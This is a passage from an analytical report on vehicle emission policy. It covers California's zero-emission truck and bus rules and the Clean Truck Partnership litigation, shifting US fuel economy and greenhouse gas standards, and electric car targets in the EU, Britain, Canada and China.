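Trucks make up 6% of the vehicles on California's roads but produce over 35% of the state's nitrogen oxides from transportation, according to CARB. CARB wrote three rules to electrify heavy vehicles. Advanced Clean Trucks required manufacturers to sell zero-emission trucks, Advanced Clean Fleets required fleet owners to buy them, and Innovative Clean Transit requires public bus agencies to buy zero-emission buses. By late 2025, CARB had stopped requiring manufacturers to comply with Advanced Clean Trucks and had voted to repeal most of Advanced Clean Fleets, while the bus rule stayed in force.

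### Who had to do what

Advanced Clean Trucks required zero-emission models to make up a rising share of each manufacturer's California truck sales from 2024. CARB's *Advanced Clean Trucks Regulation Fact Sheet* (2025) puts the 2035 share at 40% to 75%, depending on the type of truck. Manufacturers that fell short could buy credits from others. Congress cancelled the rule's waiver in June 2025, along with the one for the 2035 car rule. That August, CARB began accepting trucks that met only federal standards. But it reserved the right to enforce its own rule for the same model years if a court later found the cancellation invalid, according to the federal ruling in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025).

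Advanced Clean Fleets, adopted in 2023, covered private companies with at least 50 vehicles or more than $50 million in annual revenue. Power Progress' *CARB repeals Advanced Clean Fleets rules* (2025) notes that the rule would have applied even to out-of-state operators with a single truck entering California. Companies could phase in zero-emission vehicles, starting with 10% of their box trucks in 2025 and ending with all their long-haul tractors in 2042. Drayage trucks carry containers to and from ports and rail yards, and from 2024 their owners could add only zero-emission trucks to the state's registry. State and local agencies had to make half of their truck purchases zero-emission from 2024 and all of them from 2027.

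The Innovative Clean Transit rule dates from 2018. It requires zero-emission buses to make up 25% of bus purchases in 2023, 50% in 2026 and 100% in 2029, and entire fleets to be zero-emission by 2040, according to *Zero-Emission Vehicles Over the Years*, a timeline from GO-Biz, the governor's business office.

### Sales against the first targets

Manufacturers easily met the first overall target. CARB's *Advanced Clean Trucks Credit Summary Through the 2024 Model Year* (2025) reports that 30,026 of the 131,552 vehicles sold, or 22.8%, were zero-emission, and that manufacturers earned more than twice the credits the rule required. In *Nearly 1 in 4 new trucks, buses and vans in California go*, CARB's chair said the industry was proving the technology "ready for wider deployment".

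That conclusion holds mainly for the lightest vehicles. Tesla, General Motors, Rivian and Ford sold 93% of the zero-emission "trucks". About half of these trucks were light models that Tesla and General Motors chose to count toward the car rule instead.

Tractors, which pull trailers, are a harder test. Their 2024 target was only 5%, and 16% of those sold (422 of 2,623) were zero-emission. The table shows the results for the four established manufacturers that later sued CARB.

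| Manufacturer | Tractors sold in California, model year 2024 | Zero-emission tractors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler | 1,255 | 152 | 12.1% |
| Paccar | 760 | 13 | 1.7% |
| Volvo | 368 | 71 | 19.3% |
| International (listed as Navistar) | 54 | 0 | 0% |

Daimler and Volvo had therefore sold more than twice as many electric trucks as they needed, while Paccar bought credits from Tesla. But the percentages partly reflect a weak market for diesel trucks. *California electric truck sales jumped in 2024 amid diesel big rig shortage* (Nieves, 2025) reported that total sales of big rigs fell sharply that year, so the same number of electric ones made up a larger share.

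Nationally, 88.7% of zero-emission trucks on the road are cargo vans, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *New report shows zero-emission truck adoption keeps growing*. Vans cost less up front and need simpler charging equipment. In 2025, before Congress acted, several states that had copied California's truck rules delayed them, citing a lack of chargers.

Price was the other obstacle. CARB expected the fleet rule to save owners $48 billion in operating costs through 2050, but they would have to pay for the trucks first. CARB's *Public Hearing to Consider Proposed Amendments to the Advanced Clean Fleets* (2025) estimates that even adding battery power for just the lifting equipment on a large bucket truck costs about $79,500 extra and takes up to ten years to pay back. *California governor signs major clean truck bill* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the governor signed a law in September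 2026 to make electric truck prices more transparent.

### Why the fleet rule was the weakest

A sales mandate leaves manufacturers with the risk that nobody will buy their electric trucks. CARB intended the fleet rule to remove that risk by guaranteeing customers, but it also moved much of the burden to companies that could not redesign a truck. A manufacturer can meet its quota by selling to the easiest customers, such as delivery companies with short routes, but a fleet owner has to replace the trucks it uses. In May 2025, nobody sold an electric concrete mixer or drill rig.

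The owner also needs enough electricity at its depot, and the local utility controls how soon that arrives. CARB offered extensions for infrastructure delays. Its survey of trucks at public utilities suggests that many fleets could run electric trucks once they have enough power. About 81% of the specialized work trucks drove less than 100 miles a day, though this doesn't count the energy that equipment uses while the truck is standing still. In addition, 73% of the utilities' trucks parked on site for at least eight hours. A long-haul trucking company would have much more trouble fitting charging into its day.

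The legal position was even weaker. FreightWaves' *California guts key Advanced Clean Fleet Rules; what's next?* reports that CARB long maintained that the fleet rule needed no waiver. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in a 2004 case about fleet rules in the Los Angeles area, holding that the Clean Air Act's preemption of state emission standards can cover rules about buying vehicles as well as making them. After the California Trucking Association sued in 2023, CARB applied for a waiver that November and said it would not enforce the drayage requirement in the meantime.

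The EPA had still not decided on the request 14 months later. On January 13, 2025, a week before Trump took office, CARB withdrew it, citing the incoming administration's opposition. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the Western States Trucking Association called the withdrawal "a diversionary tactic" and argued that the Biden administration had had plenty of time to approve the request. The EPA did grant two other California waivers in December 2024, which gives the association's suspicion some support, but it had received those requests earlier.

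CARB also faced lawsuits from a group of states led by Nebraska and from associations representing companies that equip work trucks. To settle them, it agreed to propose, by October 31, 2025, repealing the private-fleet and drayage requirements, according to Sidley's *CARB Proposes to Repeal Advanced Clean Fleets Regulation*. (Sidley, a law firm, represented two of the associations.) In September 2025, CARB's board voted to repeal those requirements and the ones for federal fleets.

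State and local fleets must still buy zero-emission vehicles, but the rules are milder. Half of their purchases must be zero-emission, the 100% requirement now starts in 2030 instead of 2027, and public utilities can get exemptions more easily.

Withdrawing the request may help California if it applies again. The EPA never granted this waiver, so Congress had nothing to cancel, and the Congressional Review Act's ban on "substantially the same" rules should not block a new application.

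### The Clean Truck Partnership

Manufacturers had a separate dispute with CARB over nitrogen oxides. CARB had cut the limit for heavy truck engines from 0.20 grams per brake horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work) to 0.05 starting in model year 2024, and to 0.02 starting in 2027. The manufacturers' trade association sued in 2022, arguing that the Clean Air Act entitled its members to four years' notice. CARB wanted to avoid further lawsuits, and after nine months of negotiation the two sides announced the Clean Truck Partnership in July 2023. The manufacturers that signed it represented over 90% of California's truck market.

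The *Daimler* ruling describes the main terms:

- CARB would give manufacturers more time to prepare for new rules, ease the nitrogen oxide rule during the transition and align its later limits with federal ones.
- Manufacturers would meet CARB's rules in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over its waivers or authority. This included selling only zero-emission trucks from model year 2036, a requirement from the fleet rule that never received a waiver.
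- Manufacturers would not challenge the rules or waivers in court, or support anyone else who did.

The agreement set no penalty for breaking these promises. Paccar's chief technology officer said at the time that it provided "regulatory certainty".

Companies outside the agreement could still challenge it. In December 2024 a business group representing engine makers and their customers sued the signatories in Illinois (*Am. Free Enterprise Chamber of Commerce v. Engine Mfrs. Ass'n*). The Justice Department later filed its own complaint in the case, calling the agreement an attempt to enforce preempted standards.

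Two federal agencies also pressured the signatories after Congress cancelled the truck waivers. On August 7, 2025, the Justice Department told Daimler, Volvo and International to stop complying with the agreement, though it named no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission closed an antitrust investigation into the agreement after these three companies and Paccar promised to abandon it and avoid similar agreements with state regulators, according to Stocktwits' *Daimler, Volvo, Paccar Sue California After Trump Voids State Emissions Waivers*.

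On August 11 the four companies sued CARB. They made 99.9% of the heaviest trucks sold in the United States in 2024, according to Transport Topics. They said they were "caught in the crossfire" between California's demands and federal orders to ignore those demands. The federal government joined the case on their side.

CARB argued that the agreement was not harming the companies, since they had already disowned it. On October 27, California sued them for breach of contract and asked a court to order them to comply. Four days later, Judge Dena Coggins temporarily barred California from enforcing the agreement. She reasoned that the state was trying to enforce at least one standard that had never had a waiver, the 2036 requirement, and that its new lawsuit made the harm to the companies real.

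Coggins refused to block CARB's emission rules themselves, because manufacturers could already sell federally certified trucks in California. Her injunction is also preliminary. She found "serious questions" about the agreement's legality, a standard that requires only a fair chance of winning. By April 2026, the manufacturers and the federal government had asked for a final judgment without a trial, and CARB had asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board*.

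### Contracts as insurance against political change

The agreement gave California two years in which the largest manufacturers did not challenge its truck rules in court. But it failed when California lost its legal authority, which was the situation it was written for.

One reason is that a promise to obey a regulation can have the same legal weakness as the regulation. California could make the companies comply only by enforcing the agreement, and trying to enforce it gave them grounds for an injunction. Coggins relied on the requirement that had never received a waiver, so an agreement limited to approved standards might have done better. A promise to deliver a fixed number of electric trucks, with no reference to CARB's rules, might also have done better. No court has tested either idea in this dispute.

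The timing also favored the manufacturers, whose most demanding promise was not due until 2036. CARB eased its nitrogen oxide rule in 2023. Clean Trucking's *CARB to allow ZEV credit transfers across states, classes* (2025) reports that in July 2025 CARB let companies pool electric truck credits across states and use credits from other trucks to cover shortfalls in tractors, and that it linked these changes to the agreement.

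CARB's 1996 agreements with carmakers, which included penalties, worked better than the 2023 agreement. In the investment calculation at the start of this report, the 2023 agreement was meant to raise p, the chance that the requirements would hold. But it added nothing to F, the cost of being unprepared, which still came from rules that Congress could disable. A contract protects better against reversal if it has its own penalties and both sides deliver in stages, though a federal court might still find it preempted.

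### Why the bus rule has lasted

Transit agencies are public bodies, but public ownership does not guarantee cooperation. Public water and electricity utilities objected to the fleet rule much as private owners did, because they feared electric trucks would fail them in emergencies. The utilities sought exemptions, and on October 8, 2023, a week after the rule took effect, California enacted a law ordering CARB to give them more flexibility. Private truckers instead sued to end the rule.

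Subsidies help transit agencies afford electric buses. California's voucher program has passed $1 billion, according to CARB's *California’s clean truck and bus incentive program surpasses $1 billion milestone*. But the vouchers also cover trucks for private fleets, whose rule CARB repealed. Transit agencies can also get federal grants for buses, so subsidies may explain part of the difference.

California's power over its own purchasing best explains why some of these rules lasted. When the Los Angeles fleet rules returned to a federal appeals court, the judges held in 2007 that the state could direct what its state and local agencies buy, because it was acting as a customer and not as a regulator. Under Advanced Clean Fleets, public and private owners faced the same truck market, but CARB repealed the private duties, which needed a waiver, and kept the state and local ones, which did not.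 Airport shuttles run short, fixed routes, as buses do, but Congress cancelled the truck waiver that included California's zero-emission shuttle rule.

This power protects a rule from preemption but not from delay, as the new 2030 date for public fleets shows. It also does not guarantee a supply of vehicles. Registrations of zero-emission buses fell 32.8% nationally in 2025, according to REGlobal, just before California's requirement rose to half of purchases.

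Public purchasing also reaches only part of the market. More than 240 public utility fleets reported about 28,800 vehicles to CARB, while manufacturers sold 131,552 in the state in a single year. Before the injunction, CARB's staff expected manufacturers to sell more electric trucks than public fleets would need, so they counted no extra pollution cuts from public purchases. If manufacturers no longer have to meet their quotas, those purchases may matter more.

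Governor Gavin Newsom has tried to extend this influence. On June 12, 2025, he ordered CARB to list manufacturers that keep following its rules, so that the state can favor them in purchasing, funding and incentives. Coggins declined to block the order because any harm from it was still speculative. The order is on weaker legal ground than a decision to buy electric buses. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate their conduct.

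## US fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards under alternating presidents

Federal agencies limit how much fuel new cars burn and how much greenhouse gas they emit. Each time the presidency changed parties between 2012 and 2026, the new administration rewrote those limits.

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program in 1975, after an oil shock, and NHTSA must set its standards at the "maximum feasible" level. A company has to meet them on average across the vehicles it sells, so efficient models can offset inefficient ones. The EPA set the greenhouse gas standards under the Clean Air Act. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The EPA then had to decide whether they endanger public health or welfare, and in December 2009 it concluded that they do. This endangerment finding required the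 agency to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles.

The two programs overlap because burning a gallon of gasoline produces about 8,900 grams of carbon dioxide. A car that gets 40 miles per gallon therefore emits about 222 grams per mile. The EPA could consider electric cars when deciding how strict its standards should be, but the fuel economy law bars NHTSA from doing so. Companies can still count electric cars toward compliance with NHTSA's standards.

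The table shows the rate of improvement each administration required. The rates for 2012 and 2020 come from DieselNet's *USA*, and the later ones from NHTSA (2022), the AASHTO Journal and NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

| Rule | President | Model years | Required improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Obama | 2017–2025 | Almost 5% (greenhouse gases) |
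| 2020 | Trump | 2021–2026 | 1.5% (both programs) |
| 2022 | Biden | 2024–2026 | 8%, then 10% for 2026 (fuel economy) |
| 2024 | Biden | 2027–2031 | 2% for cars, and for light trucks from 2029 (fuel economy) |
| 2026 | Trump | 2022–2031 | Up to 1% (fuel economy); no greenhouse gas limits |

The EPA also tightened its limits in 2021 and 2024. The 2024 limits would have cut the average new car's greenhouse gas emissions by nearly half between model years 2026 and 2032.

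### The 2012 review clause

The 2012 limits extended 13 years ahead, and carmakers supported them partly because the government promised to review the limits for the last four years, 2022 to 2025. The EPA had to decide by April 1, 2018 whether those limits were still appropriate. In July 2016 the EPA, NHTSA and CARB reported that carmakers could meet them mostly with better gasoline engines.

Donald Trump won the election in November 2016. Three weeks later the EPA proposed keeping the limits, and it made the decision final on January 12, 2017, eight days before Obama left office. Carmakers complained that the agency had rushed the review and asked the new administration to reopen it. The EPA agreed in March 2017, and in April 2018 it found the limits too strict. States sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2019 because the finding did not itself change any limit. The weaker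 rule followed in March 2020.

Even without the review clause, a new president could have proposed a weaker rule. Later administrations changed standards in 2021 and 2025 without such a clause. But the clause set the decision for 15 months into the next presidential term and gave carmakers an official opportunity to ask for relief. The Obama administration finished the review early, which gave its opponents a procedural complaint. If the review had been due in 2015, the officials who wrote the limits would have conducted it.

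### Replacing a standard with a weaker one

Since *State Farm*, an agency has had to justify weakening a rule as carefully as adopting one, which takes time. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ordered the latest fuel economy revision in January 2025. NHTSA's administrator signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) 20 months later, on September 25, 2026.

The new rule requires an average of about 34.9 miles per gallon in model year 2031, down from 50.4 under the Biden standards. Most of this drop comes from a lower starting point, because NHTSA also rewrote the standards for 2022 to 2026. If the agency had only cut the yearly increase from 2% to 1% for five years, the 2031 figure would still have been about 48 (50.4 × (1.01/1.02)⁵).

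Carmakers had already sold most of those vehicles, so the rule will mainly affect cars from the 2028 model year on, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). NHTSA can lower a standard this late, but to raise one, it must by law give at least 18 months' notice before the model year. The Biden administration needed about 14 months to write its 2022 rule. At that pace, a president who took office in January 2029 could not raise the standard until about model year 2032, after the 2026 rule's schedule had ended.

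The U.S. Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* puts the saving at $1,300 per new car. But the department's own agency, NHTSA, also expects drivers to spend about $1,600 more on fuel over the life of the car. The department said yearly oil use in 2050 would be 1.3 billion barrels lower than in 2024. Compared with keeping the old standards, however, NHTSA expects drivers to burn over 121 billion more gallons of fuel through 2050, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026).

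The center and four other groups sued on October 2. So did a coalition of 26 states, counties and cities, which argues that NHTSA's new reading of the law leaves the program "toothless", according to *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Keeping the standards but setting the fine at zero

By then the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed on July 4, 2025, had already removed the standards' main sanction by setting the maximum fine for missing them at $0. According to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, the standards and reporting duties stayed in force, and companies still owed any fines for which they had received notice.

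The fine had been $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a company's average fell short. A company that sold 100,000 vehicles and missed the standard by one mile per gallon would have owed $17 × 10 × 100,000 = $17 million. In the investment calculation at the start of this report, a firm prepares only if p, the standard's chance of survival, is greater than I/F. With the fine, F, at zero, a firm would not prepare even if the standard were certain to survive, unless it expected Congress to restore the fine or had other reasons to comply.

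The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) traces the dispute over penalties for missing fuel economy standards to 2016, when the Obama administration raised the penalty rate from $5.50 to $14. The first Trump administration tried to delay the increase indefinitely and then to cancel it, but a federal appeals court struck down both attempts. In January 2021 NHTSA postponed the increase instead, and the Biden administration withdrew that postponement the next year.

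The zero fine has no expiry date, so only Congress can raise it again. But Congress passed the 2025 law through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A later majority could probably use the same procedure, since fines raise revenue. That makes the change easier to reverse than the cancellation of California's waiver, although a party would still need majorities in both houses and the president's signature. New fines would presumably not apply to cars sold while the fine was zero.

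### Rescinding the endangerment finding

On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding for vehicles and repealed every greenhouse gas standard that depended on it. Manufacturers no longer have to measure, control or report greenhouse gas emissions, even for vehicles they have already built, according to the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026).

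The proposal had also disputed the climate science, but the EPA dropped that argument from the final rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* (2026) sets out the legal case that remained:

- "Air pollution" in the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through global warming.
- Vehicle emissions do not cause enough harm to justify regulation, because ending them entirely would have a negligible effect on temperature and sea level.
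- The EPA should have considered costs in 2009.
- Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide an issue as large as climate change. The Court used this doctrine against a power plant rule in 2022.

The challengers' best answer to the first point is *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In that case, the Court also rejected the argument that American vehicles produce too small a share of the world's emissions for states to have standing to sue. The EPA replies that the decision stopped it from excluding greenhouse gases as a category but did not require it to regulate them in vehicles. All five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, so the precedent may offer limited protection.

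The challengers have also attacked the EPA's calculation that regulation would be futile. The proposal relied on a draft report by five government-recruited climate skeptics, and a federal court found that the group had violated transparency laws. The EPA substituted a new analysis for the final rule. In a motion on July 29, 2026, about 20 states and many cities and environmental groups argued that the new analysis used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton (2026) quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* but calls the complaint trivial. Courts often require agencies to let the public comment on the data behind a rule. But if the challengers won only on this point, the EPA could publish its analysis for comment and try to issue the rule again.

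The first challenge reached the D.C. Circuit on February 18. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions, but by mid-August it had set none for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suspects the challengers of delaying the case until a new president can take office in 2029. Delay also hurts the challengers, because vehicles have no greenhouse gas limits in the meantime, and one of their early motions asked the court to suspend the rescission.

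The timing could decide how permanent the change is. If the case were still open in 2029, a new administration could restore the finding through another rulemaking and then write new standards. But if the Supreme Court rules that the Act does not let the EPA regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, no later administration could do so without a new law. Since 2024, courts have decided the best meaning of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so the ruling would bind the EPA's future leaders. New evidence could not undo it either, because the EPA argued from the law and not the science.

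The EPA also says that the Clean Air Act still preempts state limits on vehicles' greenhouse gases. If courts accept both positions, there will be no federal limits, and California will need a waiver to enforce its own.

### Fines, lost credits and Ford's $19.5 billion charge

Carmakers paid more than $1.1 billion in fuel economy fines for model years 2011 to 2020. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million in 2024 for model years 2019 and 2020, after paying nearly $400 million for earlier shortfalls, according to *US Declares Biden Fuel Economy Rules Exceeded Legal Authority* (Shepardson, 2025). General Motors had paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017.

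Companies covered most shortfalls with credits, which they earned by beating the standard or bought from competitors that had. A credit is worth no more than the fine it avoids, so the 2025 law effectively made credits worthless by cutting the fine to zero, as Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* points out. Companies that had beaten the standard, such as electric car makers, lost the value of their credits, as did those that had bought credits for later use.

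In December 2025 Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges, mostly for cutting back its electric vehicle plans. That is nearly 18 times the fines the whole industry paid for those ten model years. Ford blamed lower-than-expected demand, high costs and changes in regulation.

Demand for electric cars was weak before the federal government reversed its policies. In August 2024, when the Biden standards were in force and buyers could still claim the federal tax credit for electric cars, Ford cancelled a large electric SUV and warned that this could cost it up to $1.9 billion.

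The end of the tax credit best explains the fall in electric car sales in late 2025. The law that abolished the fines in July also ended the credit on September 30, seven years early, and sales kept rising until the credit ended. Electric cars made up 5.3% of new vehicle sales in November, less than half of September's record share, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that supports the rollback. Some of that fall occurred because buyers had hurried to use the credit, but November sales of Ford's electric Mustang were also 49% lower than a year earlier.

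Regulation probably had more influence on what Ford planned to build. Under strict standards, a carmaker can have good reason to sell an electric truck at a loss, because the truck raises the company's average fuel economy and lets it sell more gasoline trucks. Without a fine or a greenhouse gas limit, that reason disappears. Ford announced its charges before the EPA repealed its limits, but the agency had proposed the repeal months earlier. Ford would probably have lost part of the $19.5 billion even under stable rules, so the full amount is not a measure of what policy changes cost.

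### Why carmakers wanted weaker rules and stable ones

A weaker standard is cheaper to meet, but carmakers also want to know which standard will apply when a model they are designing goes on sale several years later. Carmakers had asked the first Trump administration for relief, but then concluded that its plans would probably start a long legal fight with California. In June 2019, 17 of them urged the White House and the state to compromise.

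When that failed, the industry split. In July 2019 BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut their new cars' emissions by about 3.7% a year nationwide through 2026, and Volvo later joined them. This rate was lower than the 2012 limits required but more than twice the rate in the 2020 rule. The agreement protected the companies if California won in court or Trump lost the election. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of the first four companies and closed it in February 2020 without taking action.

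General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead supported the administration in court. Fiat Chrysler depended heavily on large vehicles and had paid substantial fines, so it had much to gain from weaker limits. But Ford also earned most of its profits from trucks, so the companies' products do not fully explain the split. They may also have disagreed about how long the weaker rule would last. Any that expected it to survive were wrong, because the Biden administration replaced it within two years.

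Carmakers largely welcomed the 2026 rule. Their trade association said the Biden standards had "effectively required a switchover to electric vehicles", although those standards set an average and did not require any company to make electric cars. The new rule is no more secure against the next election than the 2020 one was. The economist Sue Helper told NPR that the new rule gives American companies less practice in making the cars that other countries will want.

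## Electric car targets in the EU, Britain, Canada and China

American vehicle standards have changed with the party in the White House, but the party that adopted a rule may also weaken it. Between 2023 and 2026 the EU, Britain and Canada all eased their electric car targets or moved to do so, in several cases under the same party that had set them. China, which has no competitive national elections, raised its targets in the same period.

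### The EU's 100% cut for 2035

The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each company sells, rather than setting a sales quota for electric cars. A 2023 law requires the EU average to fall by 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2035, compared with 2021. The 2035 target would in effect end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars. Germany delayed the law for several weeks, until the European Commission, the EU's executive, promised to look for a way to allow cars that run only on carbon-neutral fuels.

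The EU first eased its limit for 2025, which averaged about 93.6 grams of CO2 per kilometer, with a fine of €95 per car for each gram above it. After carmakers warned of fines in the billions, the EU kept the limit and the fine but let companies average their emissions over 2025 to 2027. For example, a company with a limit of 93.6 grams that emitted 99 in 2025 and 93 in 2026 can now comply by reaching 88.8 in 2027. The change helps companies whose new electric models are a year late. It also gives companies a reason to delay cutting emissions if they expect the EU to ease the rule again.

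On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed weakening the 2035 target. Companies would have to offset the remaining emissions with credits for renewable fuels and for low-carbon steel made in the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). On November 4, 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a weaker version, The Brussels Times reported in *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Only the second column of this table is law.

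| Required cut from 2021 levels | Law in force | Commission proposal | Committee position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 2035 | 100% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Vans, 2030 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Vans, 2035 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The committee would let steel credits cover up to another 7.5 percentage points for cars, for a total of 95%. *Industrie automobile : le Parlement européen assouplit les objectifs de CO2 pour 2035* (Leroy, 2026) reports that the committee's text is also easier on carmakers than a compromise France and Germany reached on October 15. The full Parliament still has to vote, probably in December, and then negotiate with the national governments in the Council. In June, some of those governments wanted to keep 100%, while others thought even 90% might not be feasible.

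The share of new cars that could still have engines depends on how officials rate the emissions of plug-in hybrids. Under an 87.5% cut, new cars' average emissions could be at most one-eighth of the 2021 level. If all other new cars were electric, ordinary cars emitting as much as the 2021 average could make up one-eighth of sales, while plug-in hybrids rated at a quarter of that average could make up half. If officials doubled the hybrids' rating, their share would fall to a quarter. The rating uses a "utility factor", an estimate of how much people drive on battery power. The EU has adopted a more realistic factor that applies from November 29, 2026, but a group of governments wants to keep the old one, which would weaken the rule without changing its headline percentage.

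### Britain's moving dates and the quota behind them

Britain does have a sales quota, the zero-emission vehicle mandate, which a Conservative government based on California's. Electric cars must make up 33% of each company's sales in 2026, 38% in 2027, 52% in 2028, 80% in 2030 and 100% in 2035.

Conservative ministers had separately promised to end sales of new gasoline and diesel cars in 2030. In September 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak moved that date to 2035. He kept the quota, so the delay affected at most the remaining 20% of sales in 2030. Labour won the 2024 election and restored the 2030 date, but it will let companies sell hybrids until 2035, according to Electrical Review's *Government shifts gears on ZEV mandate, relaxes 2030 date for hybrids*. The end date got most of the publicity, but neither government changed the quota's annual percentages.

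Labour instead made the percentages easier to meet. In April 2025 it cut the fine from £15,000 to £12,000 for each car short of the target and let companies exchange one electric van credit for two car credits (Green Car Guide, 2025). The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *ZEV Mandate changes leave carmakers at risk of cliff edge by 2030* that these allowances would slow the transition and leave companies unprepared for the 2030 target.

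The allowances explain why people disagree about whether carmakers are meeting the mandate. A company can lower its electric target by selling gasoline cars with lower emissions, such as hybrids. In 2024, electric cars made up 19.8% of sales, below the target of 22%, but the government credited the industry with 24.5% after counting the allowances (Evans 2026, *Factcheck*). No company paid a fine, and the industry could save the surplus for later years.

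Electric cars made up 27.2% of new British car sales in the first eleven months of 2026, and a record 34.3% in November, according to Xinhua's *Britain's new car registration logs robust growth in November* (2026). The SMMT, the carmakers' trade association, calls the 27.2% a shortfall against the 33% target. New AutoMotive's *ZEV Mandate Drives BEV Registrations to Record Highs* (2026) puts the share that companies need after allowances at 24.6%, which would put the industry ahead.

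The SMMT has a better case about the next few years. It expects the electric share of sales in 2028 to be 14.5 percentage points below the 52% target, which implies a share of 37.5%. It also says that manufacturers have spent £15 billion since 2024 on making electric cars cheaper for buyers. They sold about 1.4 million electric cars in that time, so the spending comes to more than £10,000 per car. That is plausible, since a company short of its quota gains from any discount smaller than the £12,000 fine. But companies also discount gasoline cars, so the mandate probably accounts for only part of the £15 billion.

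### The 2026 review in Britain

The British government had promised to review the mandate by 2027. In June 2026 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, was reportedly about to cut the 2030 target from 80% to 50% after lobbying by carmakers and unions, according to Autocar's *"Huge victory": Car industry welcomes reports of dramatic cut*. Sharon Graham, who leads the Unite union, called it a "huge victory", according to Envirotec's *Industry warns against weakening of UK ZEV mandate ahead of government review* (2026).

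The government made no cut that month, but in August it opened a consultation on the rule, even though manufacturers were meeting it by the government's own account. *Review launched to shape pathway to reach zero emission driving by 2035* (2026) said they were on track to meet their 2025 targets, and cited supply chain disruption and uncertainty about tariffs and trade as the reasons for the review.

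By October Andy Burnham, also of Labour, was prime minister. *Burnham hands EV targets decision to Haigh over wife's industry links* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the Treasury and the business department wanted a 2030 target of 50%, the transport secretary preferred something nearer 60%, and the energy department wanted no change. Burnham had left the decision to another minister, Louise Haigh, because his wife advises a charging company. *Reports suggest government set to cut 2030 EV sales target to 60%* (Salisbury, 2026) described press reports in November that ministers would choose about 60%, but Burnham said they had not decided. A cut still looked likely on December 4, according to *UK hits EV sales targets!* (Jervis, 2026), but the government had not announced one. The legal target for 2030 is still 80%.

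The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, has urged ministers to keep the ZEV mandate. *Cutting ZEV Mandate will increase cost of living and harm climate targets* (Allan, 2026) reports that the committee's chair wrote that the mandate was "working effectively" and had supported billions of pounds of investment in vehicles, batteries and chargers. Companies that made those investments would lose some of their expected customers if ministers lowered the target.

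### Canada's repeal before a replacement

Canada went further than Britain or the EU in retreating from its targets. In December 2023 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government adopted a quota for electric car sales of 20% in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, with plug-in hybrids counting toward it. Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister, won an election in April 2025 and paused the 2026 target that September. In February 2026 he announced that the government would repeal the quota and rely on stricter emission standards and new subsidies for buyers.

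Canada's government published its formal proposal to repeal the electric car sales quota on August 14, 2026, when the new standards were still far from ready. *Feds move to repeal EV sales mandate without new stringent emission rules* (Murray, 2026) reported that the government expected electric cars to reach 75% of sales by 2035 and 90% by 2040 under its new approach. No company has to meet these forecasts. If the repeal goes through, only Quebec and British Columbia will regulate electric car sales, according to *Repeal of EVAS leaves feds with no ZEV mandate* (Vorano, 2026). In October the industry group Electric Mobility Canada was still responding to the proposal, so the quota remained law, with its first target suspended.

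The Canadian government's own analysis estimated that its decisions would cost drivers C$53.8 billion in extra fuel and cause C$94.2 billion in climate damage worldwide, according to *Drivers Pay $53B, Climate Costs Rise $94B* (Beer, 2026). These totals cover both the repeal and the delay to the new standards. Unlike California in 1996, Canada got no binding promises from carmakers in exchange, so carmakers have little reason to help finish the new standards quickly.

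### How China's dual-credit rule works

China's rule, which took effect in 2018, gives each carmaker two scores. One depends on the average fuel consumption of its cars, and the other on how many "new energy vehicles" (battery-electric cars, plug-in hybrids and fuel cell cars) it makes or imports. A company can use surplus new energy credits to make up for poor fuel economy, or sell them. A company that can't cover a deficit may lose permission to launch or build its less fuel-efficient models.

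The new energy target was 10% for 2019 and 12% for 2020. The government then raised it by two percentage points a year to 18% for 2023, and to 28% for 2024 and 38% for 2025. These percentages are credits per gasoline car, not shares of sales, and the government also cut the number of credits each electric car earns. Before some adjustments for efficiency, the formulas for a battery car were:

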